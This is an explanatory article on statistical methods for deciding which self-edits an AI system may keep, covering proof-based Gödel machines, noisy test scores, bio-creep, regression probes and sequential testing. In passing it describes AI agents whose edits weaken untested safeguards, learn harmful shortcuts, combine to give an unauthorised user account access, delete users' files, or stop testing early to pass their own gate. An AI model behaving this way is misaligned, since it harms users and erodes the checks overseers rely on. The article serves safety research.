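# Statistical risk control for self-modifying AI: bounding the chance that a system's edits to itself do harm

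## Background: why a higher score is not enough to accept an edit

Statistical risk control for self-modifying AI is a group of methods for deciding which changes an AI system may make to itself. An edit is a change the system proposes to its own prompts, code, tools, training procedure or weights. The system usually judges an edit by running the edited version on test problems, but the resulting scores are noisy. The methods therefore keep an edit only when a statistical test supports it, and they limit the risk that adds up over many edits. Most work explicitly on this topic dates from late 2025 and 2026. Much of it consists of preprints that have not yet been peer-reviewed and that report experiments on small systems.

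### The loop

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it work through tasks. One such agent might solve school mathematics problems and rewrite its own prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each problem. After each rewrite, it would answer 40 problems with known solutions and count how many it got right. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) used nearly this set-up, with small open models, grade-school mathematics, one prompt edit per round, and the same 40 problems in every round.

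The incumbent is the version of the agent now in use. A proposer, which may be the agent itself or a second model, suggests an edit, and the version that would result is the candidate. A gate then accepts the candidate or keeps the incumbent. The most common gate, greedy acceptance, accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent solves 24 of the 40 problems and the candidate solves 26. The candidate becomes the new incumbent, even if its higher score was due to luck. Nothing in the loop corrects such a mistake, and later edits build on it.

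### Proof as the acceptance rule

The strictest gate anyone has proposed does without scores. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program deals with the environment while another searches systematically for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life. It looks for a "target theorem" of this form:

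utility(switch to the new program now) > utility(leave the present program as it is)

Once it has the proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of leaving the program as it is. Since that means continuing to search, it includes the value of every better rewrite the search might find later. A proof therefore shows that the rewrite is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal relative to the axioms and the utility function. He also offers a weaker target theorem with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine changes itself once it has proved that the change is no worse than continuing to search.

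By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine must pass over some real improvements. Limited time and memory rule out more. Schmidhuber was not much worried by this, because humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. That answer seems too quick for learning systems, because people adopt changes all the time on evidence far short of proof. For example, proving that it helps to add "check your arithmetic" to the agent's prompt would require a formal description of the problems users will bring, which nobody has. It would also require a derivation from billions of weights to a statement about average accuracy, and nobody knows a short one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, call such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. Their example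 is a new testing tool for a coding agent, which may help in one setting and confuse the agent in another.

Proving that an edit is beneficial requires an adequate formal model and a proof short enough to find, and both are missing. Randomness alone does not rule out a proof. Schmidhuber's environment axioms may state only that the environment follows some unknown probability distribution from a given set, and his utility is an expected value. He also extends the design to hardware that behaves randomly, where a theorem holds only with some stated probability. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which proposes replacing the proof with a statistical test, describes proofs as unattainable in "stochastic, high-dimensional" settings, but high dimensionality is the greater obstacle.

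Automatic judges other than a proof searcher also have limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the fully general case, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject every non-improvement. Such a gate is possible when evaluation is bounded and the number of proposals is finite, because a procedure can then simulate every case. Real systems work within such bounds, but simulating every case is rarely practical, so they test a sample, and the results can be misleading.

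Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's group had used an empirical rule. Their success-story algorithm periodically reviewed the learner's rewards and undid any self-modification that had not been followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. Today's statistical gates are closer to this algorithm than to the Gödel machine's proof searcher, but they usually test an edit before adopting it and quantify the chance of error.

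### Noise, and what a test does about it

Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of solving any problem. On 40 problems it will average 24 correct, but single runs will typically land about 3 above or below that. This sampling noise comes partly from which 40 problems are in the set and partly from the model's own randomness, since the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a self-improving support system for supercomputer users, warns that small prompt changes can interact with this randomness and produce apparent gains that do not replicate.

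A statistical test rejects its null hypothesis only when the evidence against it is strong. Here the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. The test level, alpha, is the maximum allowed probability of accepting a candidate when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability of accepting a candidate that is better. Requiring a bigger lead at the gate lowers alpha but also lowers power. The table gives approximate chances for the running example, assuming that both versions get a fresh score each time and that all problems are equally hard.

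| The gate accepts if the candidate leads by | Edit with no effect (60% stays 60%) | Harmful edit (60% falls to 50%) | Good edit (60% rises to 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 problem or more (greedy acceptance) | 45% | 15% | 80% |
| 8 problems or more | 4% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 14 problems or more | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 1% |

Greedy acceptance keeps a useless edit nearly half the time, and it keeps an edit that lowers accuracy by ten points about one time in seven. Requiring a lead of 8 problems reduces the chance of keeping a useless edit to just under the customary 5%, but it also rejects four out of five edits that would raise accuracy by ten points. To detect a ten-point gain with 80% power at the 5% level, the agent would need roughly 280 problems for each version instead of 40.

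### How the errors add up

Testing at the 5% level limits the chance of a false acceptance, meaning the acceptance of an edit that is no better, to 5% in a single test. A self-editing system runs many tests, so the chance of at least one false acceptance can be much higher. Suppose the proposer offers 40 useless edits and the gate tests each one independently at exactly 5%. The chance that it rejects all of them is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is about 87%. That chance passes one half at the fourteenth edit. On average, the gate accepts two of the 40 useless edits as "statistically significant" improvements.

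This calculation assumes the tests are independent, but in the real loop they are not, because the same 40 problems return each round and earlier decisions determine the incumbent. The union bound helps because it doesn't require independence. It says that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Running each of 40 tests at 5% divided by 40, or 0.125%, therefore keeps the chance of any false acceptance to at most 5%, provided each test is valid at that level. The bound doesn't guarantee that validity, and reusing problems can undermine it. The stricter level also makes good edits harder to accept, as the table's last row shows. At a level near 0.125%, a candidate needs a lead of about 14 problems, or 38 correct against an incumbent's 24, and the gate would accept a good ten-point edit about one time in a hundred.

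Choosing the highest of many scores can also make an edit look better than it is. If the agent produces 40 useless candidates and records the highest score, that score will average between 30 and 31 out of 40, or about 76%, even though the true accuracy is still 60%.

### Who edits AI systems now

Researchers have built agents that rewrite themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists several, including Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself during a programming task. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues, a coding agent that edits its own Python code around a fixed language model. It keeps an archive of every version that still runs and can still edit code, and it picks parents for new versions partly by score. Because single scores are noisy, it tests each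 new version on 10 tasks, tests those that pass on 50 more, and reserves a 200-task evaluation for the strongest. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

It is less clear what caused that rise. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports from the public logs that a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks and broke about 6, out of 58. It also simulates the run with edits whose true effects varied but averaged zero. The best simulated score had a median of 51%, against the 50% that the real system reached. Selection among good and bad edits is thus enough to account for the rise, though the simulation's settings came from the same runs and the preprint does not claim to have excluded other explanations. The final gain was still real. When Zhang and colleagues moved the best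 agent to a different language model, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, against 19.0% for the original agent. But if selection produced most of the gain, the rule for selecting edits deserves as much attention as the process that proposes them.

Newer systems differ in how much of themselves they can edit and in how edits are approved. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the editing procedure itself editable. *Self-Harness* (2026) lets a model revise its harness (the prompts, tools and control code around it) and accepts only edits that do not lower the measured pass rate. *Self-Harness* also notes that higher-stakes changes would need stronger checks. In *AskALCF*, human reviewers approve every change that reaches users.

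The laboratories that train the largest models report a different kind of self-editing, in which AI systems do much of the work on their successors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in an essay that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, repeats that figure. For September the figure was more than 90% of code contributions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which draws on the company's filing for a stock-market listing. The company also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported. These figures are self-reported, and the share of code Claude wrote does not show who accepted the code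 or on what evidence. People still review at least some of it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the company's new bottleneck.

A search of research papers and press coverage found no such laboratory that had published a statistical gate like the one described above. The search did not cover the laboratories' own websites, so they may have published one there, and they may also have unpublished ones. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can observe industrial practice only through what the companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls those releases patchy and voluntary.

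### What to ask of a guarantee

When a gate does come with a guarantee, what it guarantees depends on how harm is defined. The 87% above is the chance of accepting at least one edit that is no better than the incumbent. The chance of accepting one that is worse may be much smaller. Schmidhuber's two target theorems differ in a similar way. Under either definition, the guarantee covers only the measured quantity, so an edit can raise a mathematics score and still weaken a safeguard that the 40 problems don't test.

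The strength of a guarantee also depends on how many edits it covers. A 5% error limit per edit and a 5% error limit for the whole run look alike in an abstract, but over 40 tests the whole-run limit may require each test to be 40 times as strict. For example, ZayxShawn states that the *PACE* guarantee applies to each decision and not to the run.

For the agent in the example, a 5% level holds only if the 40 problems resemble the ones the agent will meet in use, the scoring stays the same from one version to the next, and nobody, including the agent, used those problems to design the edit being tested.

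## Choosing what the guarantee covers

Before the agent in the running example attempts any test problems, its designers must decide what to compare, what counts as an error, and which measurements the gate will use. Even a gate that applies a flawless test can let the system deteriorate if the designers chose a criterion that permits it.

### A checkpoint or a training procedure

An agent that retrains itself might propose a lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. It trains a copy of the current model at the new rate, and the copy scores higher. The agent could adopt the copy, a frozen checkpoint with fixed weights, or it could adopt the new rate for all its future training.

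Wu and colleagues insist that designers choose between certifying a checkpoint and certifying a training procedure before the test, because each needs its own kind of data. The gate certifies a checkpoint by comparing the two sets of weights on freshly drawn test problems. Certifying a training procedure requires running both procedures repeatedly from new random starting points, with the same data and scoring. Each pair of training runs counts as one observation.

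Suppose the old procedure produces models that average 60% accuracy and the new one produces models that average 59%, with single runs of either typically landing about 3 points from their average. One run of the new procedure will beat one run of the old about 41% of the time. When that happens, a test on a million problems will correctly certify the new checkpoint as better. But the test gives almost no evidence about the new procedure, which is worse on average, because all million problems measure the same single run of it. Certifying a procedure doesn't certify each checkpoint either, since a procedure that is better on average can still produce a bad model on a particular run. Wu and colleagues' experiments include a certified checkpoint but no certified training procedure.

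An edit to the proposer resembles a new training procedure in that its value depends on what it later produces, which in this case is further edits. Measuring that value even once would take a whole run of self-improvement, and a score on 40 mathematics problems can't substitute for such a run.

### Better, no worse, or not much worse

Wu and colleagues count a false acceptance whenever an accepted edit's true gain is zero or negative, so useless edits are errors too. Designers who don't mind useless edits could count only harmful ones as errors.

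Whether the guarantee says that accepted edits are "better" or only "no worse" changes almost nothing for a statistical gate, unlike for Schmidhuber's proof searcher. No realistic sample can distinguish an edit with no effect from one that lowers accuracy by a thousandth of a point, so a gate that rarely accepts slightly harmful edits must also rarely accept useless ones. The two guarantees therefore require the same evidence and differ only in whether accepting a useless edit counts as an error.

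This is awkward when an edit is meant to do something other than raise the score. The agent might shorten its prompt to make each problem cheaper to solve, and its designers would be content if accuracy held up. They then need to set a tolerance for lost accuracy, which statisticians call a non-inferiority margin. The idea comes from drug trials, where a cheaper or gentler drug may deserve approval if it works nearly as well as the standard one. The null hypothesis becomes "the candidate is worse by at least the margin", and rejecting it supports the claim that any loss is smaller than the margin.

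Smaller margins require more test problems. Suppose the shorter prompt has no effect on an accuracy of 60%. The agent then needs about 30,000 problems for each version to show that the loss is under 1 point, with 80% power at the 5% level. For a margin of 5 points, it needs about 1,200.

China's medical-device regulator, the NMPA, uses a weaker criterion for some software updates. As *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes the rules, manufacturers must lock an algorithm while it is in use, and changing it normally requires a new submission. If the manufacturer has only added training data, the change is major if performance differs statistically significantly from that of the last registered version. Otherwise it is minor and needs no new submission. This reverses the burden of proof, because a manufacturer that tests on few cases will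 seldom find a significant difference even if there is a large one. Comparing with the last *registered* version is sounder, because small losses can otherwise accumulate unnoticed.

### Bio-creep

Suppose the agent's gate tolerates an accuracy loss of up to 1 point per edit, and the agent accepts twenty edits in a row that each lower accuracy by 0.9 points. Its accuracy falls by 18 points, from 60% to 42%. None of these edits was a false acceptance, because each lost less than 1 point, so a limit on false acceptances would not prevent the decline. The designers could divide the 1-point tolerance among the twenty edits, but each would get 0.05 points, and a margin twenty times smaller needs 400 times as much data.

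Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug has to be only nearly as good as the last approved one, which was itself only nearly as good as its predecessor. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether the same would happen to software that updates itself under an automatic approval rule. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only locked algorithms. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers agree on a protocol for changes in advance and then release any update that passed, but it did not specify what the protocol should contain.

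Feng and colleagues let the manufacturer propose anything, including harmful changes. They point out that companies have commercial reasons to change a product for the sake of change, for instance because competitors struggle to compare themselves with a moving target. The software in their study sorts patients into ill and healthy. They score it on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update from version f to version f′ is acceptable if, with margin ε,

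score(f′) ≥ score(f) − ε on both measures, and score(f′) > score(f) on at least one.

A manufacturer can satisfy the second requirement, which looks like a safeguard against creep, and still make the product worse. With a margin of 5 points, an update that lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25 is acceptable. So is a second update that raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. After both updates, each measure is 1.25 points lower.

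The study compares six policies. Blind approves everything, and Fixed approves nothing after the first version. Reset tests each proposal against the most recently approved version, and Baseline tests it against the original, both at the 5% level. BAC and BABR test each proposal against every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first comparison it fails. If those tests are right, neither measure can fall more than one margin below the best value any approved version has reached.

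BAC, short for "bad approval count", also limits the expected number of bad approvals, here to 0.2 within a window of 15 time steps. Each test uses up part of that allowance, and the policy recovers it once the test leaves the window. BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") gives the manufacturer extra allowance for each new benchmark, which is an approved version that tested as strictly better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues reward benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate its approval count by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

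They ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points on both measures. The table gives average sensitivity in three of the simulations, and specificity was almost identical.

| Policy | Proposals slowly deteriorate: final value | Proposals rise, then fall and rise in turn: final value | Every proposal is much better: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | no better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
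| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

In the first simulation, the manufacturer alternated between the two measures as described above for 200 time steps. Under Reset, the software lost about 7 points on each measure, ending at 71.9% specificity and 71.5% sensitivity, against 78.7% and 78.8% for software that never changed. The policies that kept older versions in the comparison lost about 1 point. Baseline failed in the second simulation because, once the software had improved, it could lose most of the improvement and still pass a comparison with the original. Baseline made up to 6.3 bad approvals on average within a single window. Reset did slightly better there than the stricter policies because it tests at a more lenient level.

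The strict policies delay improvements. In a fourth simulation, a developer retrained the same model on a growing set of patients. All the updating policies ended near 95% sensitivity, while the original model stayed at 57%. Averaged over the whole run, however, sensitivity was 82.5% under BAC, 84.0% under Reset and 92.2% under Blind. In a fifth simulation, the patient population changed over time, and BAC's error control failed when the ranking of the versions kept changing with it.

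The manufacturer in the first simulation submits only changes that make the system slightly worse, so the 7-point loss shows what Reset permits, not what usually happens. But an agent that keeps trimming its own prompt to save money could come fairly close to that pattern. Feng and colleagues doubt that any automatic rule can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic protocol in between.

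### Gains on failed tasks, changes on solved ones

Another weakness of a single average is that it can rise while the agent loses abilities its users rely on. In He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a typical edit broke almost as many tasks as it repaired. The preprint *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects and derives a condition under which the repairs outweigh the damage.

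Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. Because outputs vary from run to run, a task can count partly as failed and partly as solved. A task that the incumbent fails 30% of the time has weight 0.3 among the failed tasks and 0.7 among the solved ones, which Cai and colleagues call retained tasks. The two weights always sum to 1, so the change in the average score splits exactly:

total change = L + (1 − Z) × (average change on retained tasks)

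Here L is the contribution from failed tasks, equal to Z times the average change on them. Now let D be the average *absolute* change on retained tasks, so that a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.1 both count as 0.1. The average change on retained tasks can't be lower than −D. If D is at most δ, then

total change ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ.

An edit whose contribution L is at least λ must therefore raise the average score whenever λ > (1 − Z)δ. Here δ is a tolerance for changes on retained tasks, not a probability of error. With a failure rate Z of 0.3 and a tolerance δ of 0.02, the contribution must exceed 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. Failed tasks make up 30% of the total, so the candidate must gain more than about 4.7 points on them.

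The true values are unknown, so the validation rule works with estimates and allows for their errors. It accepts a candidate only if the estimated contribution is at least a threshold τ, the estimated change on retained tasks is at most δ, and

τ − e_L − (1 − Ẑ + e_Z)(δ + e_D) > 0.

Ẑ is the estimated failure rate, and each e is a bound on the error of one estimate. The left-hand side is a guaranteed gain, and the rule limits the probability of adopting a candidate whose true gain is smaller. If all three error bounds were 0.01 in the example, τ would have to exceed about 0.031, more than double the 0.014.

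Error bounds that small are hard to reach, because noise inflates the measured absolute change. If an edit has no effect and both versions solve each task 90% of the time, their mean scores over three runs each will still differ by about 0.15 per task on average, more than seven times the tolerance. The only way to reduce this noise is to run each task many more times. Under the bound that Cai and colleagues use, it takes about 18,000 runs to know one version's expected score on one task to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Their second rule deducts only the losses measured for the particular candidate, whereas the first deducts the full tolerance, so the second can validate some improvements beyond the first rule's ceiling.

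They also tried a gate of this kind on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Of 288 attempts to produce an edit, two passed validation on 48 tasks. Repeated runs on other tasks suggested that 26% to 39% of the attempts had met the target, depending on how the agent generated them, but the margins of error were wide. The target was a contribution of 0.05 with a tolerance of 0.50. With those values, λ > (1 − Z)δ holds only for an agent that fails more than 90% of its tasks. The experiment is therefore evidence that a cautious gate misses good edits, but it hardly tests the guarantee for edits that pass.

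Even a valid limit on D protects only the average across retained tasks. If a group makes up a share w of those tasks, its average change can be as large as δ/w. With a tolerance of 0.02, a group that makes up 10% can lose 20 points, and a group that makes up 2%, such as the tasks where a particular safeguard matters, can go from complete success to complete failure. Cai and colleagues show that a limit on the average over the worst-affected 1% of tasks would protect every group of at least that size, but in the worst case estimating that average takes about 100 times as much data.

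### Tests that look for a particular failure

Another approach is to test directly for the kinds of damage an edit is likely to do. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how a lesson that worked once can become a harmful rule. For example, a customer-service agent might learn from one satisfied customer to issue refunds without asking for a receipt, and tests on similar customers would confirm the lesson. The survey also cites work in which agents that had gained experience with harmless tasks became more likely to act on requests they should have refused.

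Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, built a gate for such lessons. The agent must write each one as a hypothesis that states when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what effect to expect and how to check it. The gate then tries the lesson temporarily on three sets of test cases, or probes. Target probes are cases where the lesson should help. Falsification probes include cases that look similar but where the lesson shouldn't apply. Regression probes are tasks that the agent already solves. By default, the lesson enters the agent's memory only if

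- the average gain on 8 target probes is at least 3 points,
- at most 5% of 16 falsification probes fail, where any drop in score counts as a failure,
- the average loss on 16 regression probes is at most 1 point.

Under Cai and colleagues' condition, large gains on failed tasks can offset losses elsewhere. Tang and colleagues require each limit to hold separately, and gains on some regression probes do not cancel losses on others. In one run, their gate committed 104 of 380 candidate lessons and rejected another 101 that had passed the target test. Those 101 failed 23% of their falsification probes on average, and a gate that tested only for improvement would have kept them all. When Tang and colleagues removed the falsification probes, the share of committed updates that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Without the archive of solved tasks, the average regression loss rose from 1.3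 to 5.2 points.

The statistical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. One failure in 16 is already 6%, so "at most 5%" means no failures. Even 16 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 17%. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of the gate that uses confidence bounds instead of the default's raw averages. That version would need at least 59 falsification probes without a failure to support a 5% limit, even with no correction for testing several lessons. The limit would also apply only to the constructed probes, and the failure rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

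### Edits that are safe alone and unsafe together

Testing each edit separately does not guarantee that the edits are safe together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give a simple example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026). One edit to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group of authorised users. Another edit, to its memory, adds the details of a bank account. A standing rule lets authorised users access any stored account. Either edit alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the account.

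To find out how often this happens without an attacker, they took edits that existing self-improvement methods had made to memory, prompts, skills and tools, and combined them in pairs while keeping the language model fixed. They kept a pair only if the original agent was safe and each edit alone was both safe and useful. The combination was unsafe in 22 of 157 such pairs (14%) on AgentDojo's banking tasks, in 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench and in 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) on Agent Security Bench. They also found 18 sets of three edits that were unsafe together although every single edit and every pair was safe. These results show that such failures occur without an attacker, but the rates depend heavily on how the researchers selected tasks and pairs, as the gap between 14% and 1.5% suggests, so they can't be used to estimate how often a deployed agent would fail.

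A gate that compares the whole candidate with the whole incumbent tests each new edit together with all earlier ones, but this helps only if some test task activates the relevant edits at the same time. In the example, a test task would have to include a request by Bob for that account. A whole-harness check of this kind still left 6 of the 22 failures on the banking tasks. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Three components with 10 stored items each have 1,300 combinations across components, and with 100 items each they have more than a million. Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead monitor the agent while it works and check a combination when all its parts become active, before the agent acts. Their monitor left 2 of the 22 failures and checked about a third of the agent's actions. It reduces harm after an edit is in place, but it doesn't give the gate a bound to apply beforehand.

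### Rare and severe harm

The way a score is calculated can also hide severe harm. Some gates limit extreme values to make the statistics easier to handle, and Wu and colleagues warn that this can change what the test certifies. Suppose an edit gains 1 point on each of nine tasks and loses 20 on a tenth. The average change is a loss of 1.1 points, but if the gate caps every change at 1 point in either direction, the average becomes a gain of 0.8 points.

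Rare harm hardly changes an average score unless each instance is weighted heavily. Suppose an edit raises the agent's accuracy by 3 percentage points but also makes it delete a user's files in one task out of 10,000. If the score treats each deletion as an ordinary failed task, the deletions lower the average by 0.01 points, and the gate will correctly certify that the average score improved. The deletions have no effect on the average if the score ignores them. Designers could count each deletion as 1,000 failed tasks, but that makes the range of possible scores about 1,000 times wider. Gates whose error bounds depend only on that range would then need about a million times as much data to detect the same gain.

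Cai and colleagues show how much an unmeasured harm can undermine a guarantee. If the score differs from what the designers truly value by at most some amount on every task and every output, then a guaranteed gain in the score guarantees a gain in true value of at least the score gain minus twice that amount. A guaranteed score gain of 0.03 therefore ensures a gain in true value only if the discrepancy is always below 0.015. An output that gets the maximum score while destroying something the designers care about has a discrepancy of 1, so the guarantee no longer ensures any gain in true value. A bound on the average score does not limit catastrophic harm unless someone measures that harm.

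The designers then need to set a separate limit and test for this harm. If no deletion occurs in about 30,000 representative tasks, they can be 95% confident that the deletion rate is below one in 10,000. They would have to rerun those tasks on copies of the files for every new edit.

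## Testing one proposed edit

Once the designers have defined an error, the gate has to evaluate a candidate edit using a limited number of test problems. Suppose they chose the most common criterion, a higher average score.

### Running both versions on the same problems

If the two versions attempt different problems, one may get an easier set. Running both on the same problems removes this source of noise. The gate uses the difference between their results on each problem, which is zero when both succeed or both fail.

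Suppose an edit raises the agent's accuracy from 60% to 70%. The candidate alone solves 15% of problems, the incumbent alone solves 5%, and the versions agree on the other 80%. If both are tested on the same problems, the difference between their scores on a random problem has a variance of 0.19, compared with a combined variance of 0.45 if they are tested on separate sets. To detect the gain with 80% power at the 5% level, the agent therefore needs about 120 shared problems instead of about 280 for each version. Using the same problems helps less when the versions agree less often, and if their successes were unrelated, the variance would be 0.45 again and there would be no gain in precision.

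Researchers who compare training procedures can pair runs in the same way, by giving both procedures the same random seed. An unmatched baseline can mislead. The first version of *SGM* reported that new training settings raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image-recognition benchmark, by 5.51 points. In the revised version, Wu and colleagues report a gain of 1.54 points over 30 matched pairs and explain that the larger figure used a different baseline.

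### Lower bounds on the gain

One way to test a candidate is to compute a lower bound on its true gain and accept it if the bound is above zero. Let X̄ be the average difference over n problems, where each difference lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, gives the bound

lower bound = X̄ − 2 × √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ).

The bound exceeds the true gain with probability at most α if the problems are independent draws from the population of interest and the designers fixed n and the candidate beforehand. It requires no other assumption about the scores, so it also works when answers earn partial credit. But it is very conservative. With 40 problems and a 5% level, the deduction is 0.39, so the candidate must lead by 16 problems. The two versions in the example get different results on only about 8 of the 40 problems, so this gate would practically never accept the edit.

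The same inequality shows how many problems are enough. The average X̄ has to exceed the deduction, but bad luck can push X̄ below the true gain g. By Hoeffding's inequality in the other direction, it falls short by more than 2 × √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) with probability at most β. The power is therefore at least 1 − β if g is at least as large as the two margins together, which means

n ≥ 2 × ( √ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β) )² / g².

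For a gain of 0.05, a level of 0.025 and 90% power, this gives 2 × (1.92 + 1.52)² / 0.0025, or about 9,500 pairs. Detecting half the gain would take four times as many. The formula holds for any distribution of differences within the range, so fewer pairs are often enough in practice.

Hoeffding's deduction is the same whether the versions disagree constantly or hardly ever. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound that uses the measured variance V instead. For differences between −1 and 1, it becomes

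lower bound = X̄ − √( 2V ln(2/α) / n ) − 14 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1)).

The first deduction is small when the versions agree on most problems. The second does not depend on the variance and is the larger of the two in small samples. With a variance of 0.19 and a 5% level, the two deductions total 0.63 on 40 problems, compared with 0.39 for Hoeffding. The two bounds are equal at just under 200 problems, and on 1,000 the empirical Bernstein deduction is 0.055, compared with 0.077 for Hoeffding. The assumptions are otherwise the same, including a fixed n.

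This makes the bound a poor choice when each observation is a complete training run. Wu and colleagues compared two training recipes on CIFAR-10, a simpler image benchmark, over 25 paired runs. The average gain was 2.35 points, but the empirical Bernstein lower bound was −79.66 points. They nevertheless listed the edit as accepted in the first version of their paper, but no longer count it as certified in the revision.

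### Counting wins and losses

When every answer is simply right or wrong, a more powerful test is available. Call a problem a win if only the candidate solves it and a loss if only the incumbent does. These are the decisive problems, and the gate can ignore the rest. If the candidate is no better, a decisive problem is at most as likely to be a win as a loss. The gate therefore computes how often a fair coin would do at least as well as W wins against L losses:

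p = [ C(M, W) + C(M, W + 1) + … + C(M, M) ] / 2^M, where M = W + L.

Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k problems out of M. The gate accepts the candidate if p is at most α. Statisticians call the test exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities rather than an approximation. The problems must be independent, and the designers must fix the number of problems in advance.

A score of 26 against 24, which was enough for greedy acceptance, could come from 5 wins and 3 losses. A fair coin gives at least 5 heads in 8 flips 36% of the time. With 7 wins and 1 loss, p would be 3.5% and the candidate would pass.

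Wu and colleagues used this test on an image classifier that they trained further in two rounds, with 25,000 randomly drawn pairs each time. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, and the gate accepted it. The second had scored 0.43 points higher than its parent on development data, but it had 401 wins and 405 losses in the confirmation test, so the gate kept the incumbent. Wu and colleagues point out that this result does not show that the second candidate was harmful.

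### Looking before the end

Each test run uses compute, so an agent has a reason to check the results as they come in and stop as soon as the candidate edit passes. Doing this with a fixed-sample test invalidates the test's error guarantee, because each check gives a useless edit another chance to pass by luck.

Suppose the gate applies the exact test at the 5% level after every decisive problem, and the edit has no effect. The candidate passes at once if it wins the first five, which happens 3.1% of the time. If it loses one of those five, it can still pass by winning the next three, which adds another 2.0%. By the twentieth decisive problem, the chance that it has passed at some point is 9.9%, compared with 2.1% for a single test at that stage. If the checking never stops, an edit with no effect is certain to pass eventually.

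Statisticians have known of the problem since the 1940s, and one of them called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". It remains common, according to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, a review by Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022). They describe a widely publicised experiment on "power posing", whose lead author later disavowed the conclusion. Her team tested about 25 people, then 10 more, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after seeing whether their results were significant.

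### Evidence as winnings

Ramdas and colleagues would rather give researchers a test that allows for peeking than forbid it. Their approach treats the test as a bet against the null hypothesis. A gambler starts with a wealth E of 1 and, before each decisive problem, stakes a fraction λ of it on a win at even odds. The wealth then changes as follows:

after a win, E becomes E × (1 + λ); after a loss, E becomes E × (1 − λ).

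If the candidate wins decisive problems with probability q, the wealth changes on average by a factor of

q(1 + λ) + (1 − q)(1 − λ) = 1 + λ(2q − 1).

For a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, q is at most one half, so the factor is at most 1. The gambler can't expect to make money, however the earlier bets turned out. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the null hypothesis. This running wealth is a simple example of an e-process, a measure of evidence that the gate may inspect at any time. Ville's inequality limits how often it misleads:

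if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that E *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops when their wealth reaches 1/α. If that happened with a probability above α, the average wealth would be more than α × 1/α = 1, which is impossible when every bet is fair or unfavourable. Because the bound covers all the looks at once, the gate can check after each problem, stop early or ask for more problems without planning this in advance. It can also vary the stake, as long as it sets each stake before seeing the result. The bound still requires that, for a candidate that is no better, the next decisive problem is never more likely to be a win than a loss, given everything seen so far.

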